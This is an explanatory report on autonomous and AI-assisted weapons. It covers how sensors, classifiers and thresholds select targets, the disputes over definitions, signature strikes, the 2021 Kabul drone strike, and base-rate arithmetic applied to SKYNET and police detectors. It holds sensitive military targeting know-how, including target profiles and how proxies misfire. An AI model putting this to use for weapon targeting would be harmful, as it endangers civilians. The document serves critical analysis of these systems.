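# Weapons That Fire Automatically on Detected Threats: Errors, Stakes and Oversight

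## How a weapon comes to fire on a detected pattern

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. People choose where and when to activate it and what kind of target it should look for. Its sensors and software then find objects or people that match that description, and the weapon fires on them, which the military calls engagement.

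Weapons like this are older than the current argument about artificial intelligence. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy uses to shoot down missiles close to a ship, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such guns have mostly targeted missiles and aircraft, in places with hardly any civilians. He expects that to change. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, lets a weapon search for vehicles or people in cluttered surroundings, where many harmless things look roughly like a target.

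### From sensor to shot

Suppose a drone circles above a road, looking for military trucks to attack. Its camera produces a sensor reading, which is a grid of brightness values renewed many times a second. A radar would instead supply the strength and delay of echoes. Software then separates one patch of the image from the background because the patch moves, is warm, or has a hard edge. This step, called detection, establishes only that some object is there.

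A classifier, a program that assigns an input to a category, then processes the patch. Older classifiers compare measurements with a library of stored signatures. Newer ones are often neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on labelled pictures until the output fits the labels. Both kinds typically produce a score, such as 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1 for "military truck". That score can be read as a 91% chance that the object is a military truck only if checks against real cases show that objects scored 0.91 are military trucks about 91% of the time.

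People set a threshold before the mission. The system treats an input x as a target whenever its score s(x) is greater than the threshold t. The drone in the example attacks if t is 0.90 but flies on if t is 0.95. The category and the threshold are both part of the target profile, the set of sensor conditions that causes a weapon to apply force. When it attacks, the drone follows the patch from frame to frame and dives on it.

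Each step uses the output of the step before it, so an error in one component can have a "domino effect" on another (Conn, 2025). If the detection software merges a van and the trailer parked behind it into one patch, the classifier scores them as a single object, and comparing that score with a threshold will not reveal the mistake.

All of this comes at the end of a longer process. In the NATO procedure that Sari describes, political leaders approve the kinds of target that forces may consider. Staff then locate and describe candidates, review whether each one is a lawful target, and rank those that pass. Just before firing, the people carrying out the attack must confirm that what they are about to attack is the approved target. A weapon can take over the last part of this process, but Sari thinks it unrealistic, for now, that one could run the whole sequence on board, since it has far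 less computing power and information than a headquarters.

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter piece drawn from the same research, distinguishes what people do from what the weapon does. People choose the category of target, build the profile and set the confidence level that a match must reach. The weapon gathers the data and makes the match, so it selects the individual object that will be hit. A commander may be certain that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object on the road is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van, and no person looks at the object before the weapon fires.

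### Five weapons on the same chain

A landmine has the shortest chain, with no classifier that could make an error. A single crude sensor condition, such as pressure on a plate, sets off the charge, and a farmer's footstep meets that condition as well as a soldier's does.

Phalanx carries out every step of an engagement without operator input. Its radar searches the sky, its computer evaluates which tracked objects are threats, and the system fires its gun and then checks whether it has destroyed the target. It relies on fairly simple physical evidence, mainly an object's speed and direction.

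The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that waits over an area until it finds something to attack. It can set out with no prior information about target locations. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, it breaks off the attack.

A sentry gun monitors a strip of ground. South Korea's SGR-A1, developed for the border with North Korea, combines a machine gun with daylight and infrared cameras and detects people by their heat and movement. Accounts differ on whether it has a mode that fires without a soldier's approval.

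Drones and bombs that recognise objects from camera images are the newest group. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, has a mode that learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and compares the camera's image with them. Ukrainian drones with AI to identify their targets killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in an attack described in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026).

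These weapons differ in how strongly the pattern they detect shows that a target is lawful. A Harpy homes on radar emissions, which are close to being what makes an air-defence radar a lawful target. An image classifier relies on what the Lieber Institute calls proxy features, visible traits that stand in for the legally relevant ones. A sentry gun in a closed border zone has weaker evidence still, because it detects only that a person is there. Whoever chose the zone assumed that anyone in it would be hostile.

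### Who can stop the shot

Weapons with the same sensors and classifier can differ greatly in how much they let a person intervene. In one arrangement, the software finds and marks a possible target, and an operator must approve each shot before the weapon fires. Soldiers call this having a human "in the loop". Under the definition at the start of this section, such a weapon is not autonomous, no matter how much of the searching it does.

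In another arrangement, the weapon fires unless someone stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, calls this "human on the loop". The person can only veto the weapon's action, so the safeguard depends on how much time they have to do so. The US military counts these supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without further input, even though an operator can override them.

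A weapon is "human out of the loop" when nobody intervenes after launch, as with an unsupervised Harpy. Even then, people have chosen the area and the category of target beforehand. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, describe weapons wholly beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility, and the systems above are consistent with that view.

Automatic firing is often a setting rather than a fixed property of the hardware. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air defence system and munitions like the Harpy as weapons that can, "under defined conditions", choose and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Under other conditions, a crew may control the trigger. This makes it hard to establish afterwards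 whether a person or the weapon made the decision to fire in a particular strike. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, counts Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher drones among weapons with a fully autonomous mode, but adds that it is unclear whether either side has used that mode, since a person normally supervises the missions.

### The dispute over the definition

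Most official definitions, including those of the US Department of Defense in Directive 3000.09 and the International Committee of the Red Cross, center on weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The first difficulty with this wording is the word "select".

In 2015 the Red Cross interpreted "selecting" a target broadly, to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. Britain interpreted the term narrowly in 2018. In the British view, the Phalanx automatic gun detects targets that meet parameters set by a person, which falls short of selecting them by its own reasoning. The Phalanx is therefore an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross interpretation but arguably not under the British one.

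A definition's scope also depends on whether it joins the verbs with "and" or "or". One bill in the U.S. Congress covers any weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The "or" would seem to bring in a gun that only identifies targets by itself and waits for a soldier to fire. Another bill keeps "select and engage" and expressly includes weapons under an operator's supervision.

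Diplomats had the same argument in Geneva, in a Group of Governmental Experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's chair dropped "identify" from the draft in May 2025 and restored it in December. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that international forums still had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, and in July Tan (2026) lamented in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what the term meant. On 4 September 2026, the group adopted a characterisation by consensus. The text keeps the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage". It applies to weapons and other technology "operating together" if the whole can do all three, with deadly results, without its operator stepping in.

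EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points to a remaining problem with the words "capable" and "operating together" in the diplomats' text. In a modern network, one sensor may supply the data, a separate program may analyse it and a third device may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the text could make a sensor or an analysis program part of an autonomous weapon merely because its data might feed into an attack. It is unclear whether the diplomats intended this.

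Two exclusions from the definition are less contentious. The group's draft of June 2026 excluded any system for which people determine the specific target, such as a missile that flies to coordinates chosen by a person. Many delegations also exclude landmines, which react to whatever touches them without choosing between targets, and which a separate protocol already governs.

Heller, who teaches international law in Copenhagen, objects to saying that such weapons "decide" anything, because they carry out targeting rules that people wrote. In his view, when one of them kills, a human has decided to kill. This argument is persuasive about responsibility but less helpful for understanding errors, because the people who wrote the rule chose a category of target, while a wrong shot is fired at a particular individual whom none of them had in mind.

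### Systems that only recommend

A decision support system is software that proposes targets or ranks suspects and leaves the decision to attack to a person. Two examples, neither of which can fire a weapon, are the Pentagon's Project Maven and Israel's Habsora. Project Maven detects and labels objects in video and satellite images for analysts. According to press reports, Habsora cross-references phone, image and location data, and may check, for instance, that a suspect phone number is at a particular address before it raises an alert.

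Evidence about such software still bears on autonomous weapons, because both turn data about a person or object into a category, and the same measures of error apply to both. With such software, a human stands between the output and the strike, but that human's role can shrink. Sari observes that some automated processes leave the operator's decision open, while others may narrow it to confirmation. Where an operator confirms nearly everything, a wrong classification leads to a strike almost as directly as it would in a weapon that fires by itself.

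The comparison is limited because a headquarters can combine many sources and take more time, while a munition has only its own sensors and a few seconds. But the munition's task may be far easier, such as identifying whether a signal comes from a known type of radar. Error rates for one kind of system therefore do not apply to the other, though errors often arise in the same ways.

### Counting the errors

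The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants and other military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian.

A classifier can fail in two ways here. A false positive is a person or object wrongly classified as a target, and a false negative is a real target that the classifier misses. Suppose a system observes 1,000 people, 100 of them fighters and 900 civilians, with these invented results:

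| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Civilians | 45 (false positives) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of real targets among everything the system examines, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the classifier finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly classifies as targets, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 out of 135, or about 67%.

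People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. The false positive rate is the share of all 900 civilians who set off an alarm, which is 45, or 5%. Those 45 false alarms make up one in three of the 135 alarms. A manufacturer who advertises a 5% false positive rate and a critic who objects that one in three alarms is wrong could both be describing this table correctly.

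Raising the threshold can only remove alarms, so the 45 false positives in the table will fall or stay the same, and the 10 missed fighters will stay the same or increase. Lowering it has the opposite effect. For a given classifier and set of people, changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once.

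## How hostile activity is turned into a pattern

The table of errors above is based on the assumption that each of the 1,000 people was known to be either a fighter or a civilian. No sensor can measure that difference. A camera measures light, a microphone measures sound, and a phone network records which handset called which. Whether a person or object is a lawful target is a legal question, and the answer may depend on a man's role in an armed group or on what soldiers are doing inside a building. A classifier can therefore detect only a measurable stand-in for hostility or legal status.

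### Target profiles

A 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British non-profit, centres on this substitution. A gunner who fires a shell has decided where and when it should land. A landmine or an anti-radar missile applies force wherever and whenever something matches its target profile, without anyone having chosen that particular place and time.

An anti-personnel mine's profile may simply be a weight of more than 10 kg, which children and goats can match. An anti-vehicle mine might require more than 150 kg, which rules out a person on foot but not a tractor.

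Tightening a profile, like raising a threshold, means the weapon fires on fewer bystanders but misses more of its intended targets. Only a profile that is a better stand-in for those targets can reduce both kinds of error.

Commanders need to know what besides the intended targets fits a weapon's target profile. Moyes imagines a weapon that homes in on the heat of any vehicle engine. If its makers test it only on armoured vehicles, they could truthfully report that it hits armoured vehicles, and the commander would not learn that it also hits buses. Machine learning makes this problem harder because people may be unable to find out which features trigger recognition, and an object that causes a false alarm may look nothing like a target to a person.

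According to *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), intelligence staff, working far from the weapon, perform roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

### Objects, conduct and membership

| Kind of target | What sensors or records can show | What makes it a lawful target | What else might match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A tank's shape, a radar's emission | Its contribution to military action | A bulldozer with a similar engine |
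| Conduct | Carrying a rifle, digging by a road, approaching a post | Taking a direct part in the fighting | A farmer, a road crew, a lost driver |
| Membership | Contacts, movements, phone use | A continuing combat role in an armed group | A relative, a shopkeeper, a journalist |

The features that give military objects their legal status as targets also produce the signature that the weapon detects. A tank's armour and gun shape how it looks and sounds, and an air-defence radar must emit signals to search the sky. An enemy who wants the military benefit of these objects therefore has to produce the signature.

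Conduct is weaker evidence of hostility, because the same movements serve many purposes. A man digging a hole by a road may be burying a bomb or mending a pipe, and the two differ in what he puts in the hole and why.

Membership in an armed group may not be visible at the moment of attack. Analysts infer it from records of whom a person calls and where they go, but fighters' records also include ordinary activity, such as calling their mothers and going to the market. Decision support systems such as the American program SKYNET and Israel's Lavender, both covered in later sections, use inferences of this kind.

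The law most broadly permits attacks on people whose status is hardest to observe. Wood (2026) explains in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that a civilian who joins in the fighting is a lawful target only while doing so, but attackers may target a member of an armed group who has a continuing combat role at any time and in any place. Someone mistaken for such a member can therefore be attacked while asleep at home.

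### Signature strikes

For years the United States killed people because of their conduct and suspected group membership, using drones that people flew and fired by remote control. In a signature strike, the attackers do not know who the target is and act on characteristics they associate with terrorist activity. According to Heller's *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), the vast majority of American drone attacks were signature strikes. Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) cites a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were leading figures. The surveillance combined continuous video with algorithms that traced individuals and networks, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012).

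A "personality strike", by contrast, targets a known individual, such as Anwar al-Awlaki, whom the US killed in Yemen in 2011. Even when the target's name is known, the strike can still kill the wrong person. Airwars reports that after a strike aimed at a supposed al-Qaeda leader killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer, a US official conceded that the military was no longer confident about whom it had hit.

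The US government kept its signatures secret, but Heller discussed several of the roughly 14 in a lecture that the UCLA International Institute (2013) reported. A strike is lawful only if fitting the signature makes someone a lawful target and the evidence is good enough to show that the person targeted fitted it. Heller asked whether each strike met both conditions.

Heller accepted two signatures: transporting weapons, and a known al-Qaeda compound. A compound with mainly civilian uses qualified only if it was serving a military purpose at the time. Heller rejected three others outright: being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, consorting with known militants, and travelling by truck in a group of armed men through territory al-Qaeda controlled. Whether "facilitating" terrorism qualified depended on what the word covered. Guiding an armed group or supplying ammunition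 during fighting would be enough, but recruiting, fundraising or giving fighters a meal and a bed would not.

Transporting weapons passes as a signature, but merely being armed does not, because nearly all men in Yemen are armed. On aerial video, though, a truck delivering rifles might look just like a truck full of men who own rifles. Better cameras and classifiers help only with Heller's question about evidence. They could establish beyond doubt that six men in a truck have guns without making it any clearer whether anyone may shoot at them.

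The evidence was often thin as well. Heller said that confirming membership of an armed group requires tracking a person over time, intercepted communications and human sources. Signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-level militants, who seldom receive that much scrutiny, and the most controversial strikes took place in parts of Pakistan and Yemen where intercepts and informants were scarce. Heller also disputed the US government's position that the laws of war governed all of these strikes.

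### When the labels are wrong

The same assumptions can affect how a strike's casualties are recorded. Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration's counting method in effect treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic. Article 36 worries that if age, sex and being near an explosion are enough to classify a dead man as a combatant, someone may argue that they are enough for a weapon to choose whom to kill.

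The danger is more direct for machine learning, because a classifier learns whatever rule produced its labels. To take invented numbers, suppose a training set labels 1,000 men as combatants, but 300 of them were civilians. A classifier that reproduced every label would be wrong about those 300 people, yet it would score 100% on a test that used the same labels. Militaries seldom publish their training data, but the accuracy of any program trained on past strikes would depend on how carefully someone had investigated who was killed.

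### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

In the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone crew killed an aid worker and nine members of his family. People, not an autonomous weapon, interpreted the video and decided to fire. But they were comparing the activity around a car with a pattern of hostile activity, and there is an unusually full record of how they came to see each act as fitting it.

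Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 US troops and more than 100 Afghans. At a U.S. Central Command (2021) briefing, General Kenneth McKenzie said that more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats had arrived in the 36 hours before the strike, some of them conflicting. They repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, when a white Corolla pulled up.

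The table below combines McKenzie's timeline with the analysts' reasoning, which comes mostly from internal documents described in Khan's (2023) New York Times article, *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*. The last column draws mainly on an earlier Times investigation, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*.

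| Time | What observers saw | How they interpreted it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | The Corolla stops at the compound and a man hands over a bag | The expected car at the expected place | Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for a US aid group, was collecting his boss's laptop from the boss's home |
| 11:19 | Men unload bags and jugs at another compound | Consistent with a report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | The compound was the aid group's office |
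| During the day | The car makes many stops | An "erratic route" to avoid cameras | Ahmadi was driving colleagues to work, on an errand and home |
| 2:00 to 3:47 | Men load the trunk with care | Explosives, judging by "careful handling and size" | They were loading water for Ahmadi's family, whose neighbourhood had lost its deliveries |
| 4:51 | The car backs into a walled courtyard near the airport, and a man approaches it | A staging point and an accomplice | Ahmadi was home, and his cousin and the children had come out to meet him |

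At 4:53 a Hellfire missile hit the car. It killed 43-year-old Ahmadi, his cousin Naser, his 20-year-old son Zamir and seven children aged 2 to 16. The military called the strike "righteous" and took more than two weeks to admit it was a mistake.

The next morning, attackers did fire rockets at the airport from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the compound. The description in the intelligence therefore matched a real attacker, but also a great many other people. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan.

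The analysts' mistake can be put as a ratio. An observation supports a suspicion only if it is more probable when the suspicion is true than when it is false:

P(observation | attacker) ÷ P(observation | innocent driver)

A man would load heavy containers carefully whether they held explosives or water. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the sight should have changed the analysts' minds very little. They took it as confirmation because they already suspected the car. The military then judged Ahmadi's cousin a combatant because the two men were together. The fireball after the missile's impact also seemed to confirm that there had been a bomb, until investigators concluded that a propane tank was the most likely cause.

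Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people for the official review. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) gives his finding that execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns led to the deaths, but that nobody broke the law. He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during missions and a review of how teams check for civilians. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike that killed 10* reported that video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but that no one noticed the child at the time.

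Said blamed the compressed timeline for some of the errors and treated the case as very unusual. Just Security objected that the errors lay in methods the military had refined over many years. The objection seems right about the pattern, because the crew followed the car for eight hours, and the extra hours mostly gave them more ordinary acts to misread. A classifier might at least have scored the loading of the trunk the same way whatever the car had done earlier. But someone would have had to give it a profile of a threat, and based on that day's intelligence, the profile would have included a white Corolla.

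### The farmer, the medic and the wounded fighter

Wood thinks machines could handle more of the difficult cases than their critics believe. One such case is a farmer with a rifle in a civil war where civilians and fighters carry the same weapons. The law presumes that a person of doubtful status is a civilian, so carrying a gun is not enough to make him a target. Wood suggests that the weapon not fire until someone points a gun at friendly troops or legally protected people. He considers detecting this a task for object recognition.

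That rule would spare the farmer on his way to the fields, but it might not if he shot at a jackal with a patrol somewhere behind it, because software can measure where a barrel points but can't determine why he is aiming there. The rule would also miss lookouts, people who call in mortar fire by phone and many of those who plant roadside bombs, although they may all be taking a direct part in the fighting. Wood would treat these people as civilians until there was conclusive evidence, and so accept more false negatives.

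An enemy uniform is another imperfect proxy for who may be attacked. Wood says that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, but military medics and chaplains may wear uniform too, and the law protects them from attack. Designers could add a second profile for things the weapon must not hit, such as anything marked with a red cross. Article 36 objects that many types of vehicle serve as ambulances and that their markings are not always visible. Its more fundamental objection is that the law presumes people are civilians, whereas a list of protected signs would put the burden on them to identify themselves.

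Wood counts Robert Sparrow's 2015 paper on surrender, *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, among the works that doubt autonomous weapons can distinguish fighters who are giving up. Some critics argue that recognising surrender means attributing an intention, which machines cannot do. Wood replies that the law requires only a clear expression of that intention. A soldier can lay down his weapon and raise his hands, wave a white flag or call out, and software can learn to recognise such signals. Some South Korean sentry guns reportedly do so already. This is a good answer for a gun that watches one strip of ground with cameras and a microphone, but a weaker one for a munition diving on a tank, because the crew may have only a few seconds and no gesture that the munition's sensor would detect.

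Fighters have no agreed signal to show that they are badly hurt. A wounded fighter remains a lawful target if he keeps shooting, but not if he can no longer defend himself. From above, a man lying still beside a rifle could be a sniper or unconscious. The law protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of action. Wood takes this to depend on what the attacker could reasonably know, so infantry in a trench must meet a higher standard than a pilot. Wood argues that this does not reward fitting poor sensors, because a weapon's limitations restrict where commanders may use it and do not excuse them when it fails.

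Some civilians take part in fighting for only a day. Suppose a shopkeeper carries ammunition to a combat unit on Monday and is back at work in his shop on Tuesday. He was a lawful target on Monday at most, but a classifier that scores people on their past contacts and movements might rate him just as highly on Tuesday, because Monday's records have not changed.

Wood also has an argument that does not depend on the stand-in working. He imagines an enemy command post with up to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. An armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Critics might say that the drone singles these civilians out for attack, while the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood answers that the commander is attacking the command post either way, and that the drone kills fewer people.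 This is a strong reason to prefer the drone to the bomb. It gives much less support to using the drone where nobody would have dropped a bomb, because a civilian killed by mistake there would otherwise have lived.

### Profiles of military objects only

Since most of these cases involve people, designers could restrict profiles to military objects, which would also fit the proposed ban on targeting people. Wood sees wide scope for such weapons in wars between regular armies, where the main task is often to recognise a tank or a jet. Combining radar, sound and heat can make recognition more reliable. The armed farmer and the surrendering infantryman would no longer be targets, but they might still be harmed by a strike on a nearby object.

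Target profiles do not reliably separate vehicles in military use from those in civilian use. Some anti-tank weapons detect targets by a particular sound or ground vibration, which heavy farm or construction machinery can also produce. Russia and Ukraine, both short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and mount assaults. A profile limited to military models would miss a van full of assault troops, but adding vans would put civilian drivers and the wounded at risk.

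Buildings are even harder to match to a pattern. Under the laws of war, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use, provided that it contributes effectively to military action and that attacking it offers a definite advantage at the time. A tank is military by nature and can be recognized by its shape. A school with a military headquarters in the basement can look like any other school, and it may regain its protection when the soldiers leave, without any change visible to an overhead camera. Restricting profiles to objects therefore works well for tanks, warships and incoming missiles, but much less well for trucks and buildings.

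A profile that works as designed can still have very different results on different roads. Suppose Moyes's weapon that homes on engine heat is equally likely to find any vehicle on a road with five military trucks and fifteen civilian ones. A single shot then has a 25% chance of hitting a military truck, even though the weapon detects engine heat correctly every time.

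## Why most alarms are false when real targets are rare

The heat-seeking weapon on that road would mostly hit civilian vehicles because there were more of them. A classifier's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, also depends on how common targets are, as well as on how well it separates them from everything else.

### The same classifier in a bigger crowd

The invented classifier in the first table found 90 of 100 fighters and wrongly flagged 5% of 900 civilians. If an army uses it in a town of 100,000 people, again with 100 fighters among them, it still finds 90 fighters but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 civilians. That makes 5,085 alarms in all. Precision falls from 67% to 1.8%, even though the classifier's error rates haven't changed.

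The general formula comes from the same two counts. Among everyone examined, the share who are targets and set off an alarm is the sensitivity times the base rate. The share who are not targets and set one off is the false positive rate times what remains, 1 − base rate. Together these make up all the alarms, so:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

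This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. For the town, it gives (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999), or 0.018.

The rule is easier to apply in one's head using odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by the likelihood ratio from the Kabul case, sensitivity ÷ false positive rate, which here is 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18. In the first table, the odds were 1 to 9 before the alarm and 2 to 1 after it. In the town, they are 1 to 999 before and about 1 to 55 after.

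| Base rate | Precision if 5% of non-targets set off an alarm | Precision if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% |

(Sensitivity is 90% throughout.) As a rough guide, most alarms will be false unless the false positive rate is lower than the base rate.

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they overlook how rare real targets are. In 2006, US agencies hoped to find terrorist plots by searching records of calls, e-mails and purchases. The security technologist Bruce Schneier examined this idea in *Data Mining for Terrorists*. He assumed a trillion such events a year, ten real plots and a false positive rate of 1%, and calculated that the police would face 27 million false alarms a day. By contrast, he argued, data mining works for credit card fraud because thieves misused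 about 1% of American cards each year, their purchases followed a recognisable pattern, and a false alarm led only to a phone call.

A reader objected in a comment on Schneier's essay that he had counted cards in one case and events in the other. The objection is fair, because the number of non-targets depends on whether one counts people, phone calls or frames of video. A false positive rate means little unless the person reporting it says which unit was counted.

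### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

SKYNET, a decision support system, scored phone users by how closely they resembled couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *SKYNET* (2012), 20 slides by staff of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and The Intercept published them as *SKYNET* (2015).

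The analysts used phone metadata, which shows details such as when a phone made a call and which mast carried it, but not what anyone said. They searched about 55 million phone identifiers that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, looking for other people who used their phones in similar ways to known couriers. They deliberately did not trace the couriers' contacts. For each identifier, they computed 80 features of its calls and movements. Couriers, for instance, used more phone masts than most people because they travelled more.

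The team's first method averaged the known couriers' features and measured how close everyone else was to that average. It worked badly, flagging 20% of all other phone users in order to find half the couriers. The team then tried a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, learned from a random part of the data, and a phone user's score depends on how many trees classify them as a courier.

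The team had only seven known couriers. They trained the program on six of them and on random phone users, whom they assumed to be innocent, then tested whether it could pick out the seventh. They repeated this with each courier left out in turn, using 100,000 random users. With the threshold set so that the program missed half the couriers, it flagged 0.18% of the random users. To find more training examples, the analysts then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The false positive rate fell to 0.008%.

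Both figures look tiny, but 55 million is a very large number of phones. Nobody outside the agency knows how many real couriers were among them. If there were 1,000, the results would be roughly these:

| | At 0.18% | At 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| False matches | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Real couriers found | 500 | 500 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 10% |

With 100 couriers instead of 1,000, even the better version would have a precision of only about 1%.

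The program still did 46 times better than chance. The agency was already monitoring six of the 100 highest-scoring phones, while a random 100 would have included 0.13 monitored phones on average. But it wasn't already monitoring the other 94, and monitoring a phone doesn't prove that its owner was a courier. Among those who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the top scorer was probably Ahmad Zaidan, whom the slide labels both a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. He was the channel's Islamabad bureau chief and often travelled to conflict areas to report, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?*.

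Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told the news site Ars Technica that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on, and that the agency's assessment was worthless if it had used the same records for both. In milder messages to SC Magazine, he called the random forest a good algorithm but said the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

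Ball's criticism does not apply to the couriers, because the team left each one out of the training data in turn. It may apply to the innocent users, because the slides do not make clear whether the same 100,000 people were used for both training and testing. If they were, the real false positive rate was probably higher than reported, since a random forest can more or less memorise its training examples.

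His complaint about the small numbers is valid either way. If a program finds four of seven couriers, its real sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The published false-match rate of 0.008% amounts to eight people in 100,000, so a few more false matches would have changed it considerably.

Defenders of the agency also pointed to how it used the scores. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether SKYNET had been a basis for targeting. The article says the program probably did not choose targets by itself, and that such scores were more likely one source among several. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that American drones had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, so the government was evidently not treating all 99,000 false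 matches as threats.

No published evidence shows that the scores alone led to a strike, though Just Security adds that nobody can be sure without more openness about the drone program. This reply is reasonable but limited, because it relies entirely on the other evidence. Even under the favourable assumptions in the table, an analyst who treated a match as near-proof would be wrong nine times out of ten.

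### Scanners and microphones

Outsiders can't check SKYNET's matches. They can check some police detectors, which send an officer to look.

In the summer of 2024, New York's police tested Evolv's AI weapons scanners at 20 subway stations. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reported that 2,749 scans over 30 days produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. The police gave a false alarm rate of 4.29%, which is the share of all scans that were false alarms and so very close to the false positive rate. Precision for guns was zero. If every knife counts as a weapon, 12 of 130 alarms were correct, or 9%, but the police would not say whether any of the knives were illegal.

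The trial doesn't show how often the scanners miss guns, because there may have been no guns to detect. At the trial's false positive rate, every million passengers would set off about 43,000 false alarms.

Gunshot detectors are harder to judge. ShotSpotter, the best-known system, uses microphones around a city to pick up bangs. Software classifies each sound, and the company's staff review the recording before they alert the police. The Chicago inspector general's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from a period that ended in May 2021. Officers had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and had found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556. The report gives this as 9.1% of all alerts, and it is 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome.

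SoundThinking, the system's maker, argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert isn't false just because police find no evidence. Someone can fire into the air and drive off before they arrive, so it would be wrong to conclude that nine in ten alerts were false. But the company also treats the alert itself as evidence of gunfire, which is circular if the question is whether the alerts are right.

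A later audit, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, separates the doubtful cases from the clear ones. In June 2023, New York's officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings and found that 47 were something else, such as firecrackers. They could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. Precision was therefore between 13% and 95%, and the police did not collect the data needed to narrow that range. They told the auditors that later investigation might confirm more of the alerts as shootings. The unconfirmed and unfounded alerts took up 427 hours of police time that month.

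New York's contract measured something else. It set a target of 90% for this ratio:

published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

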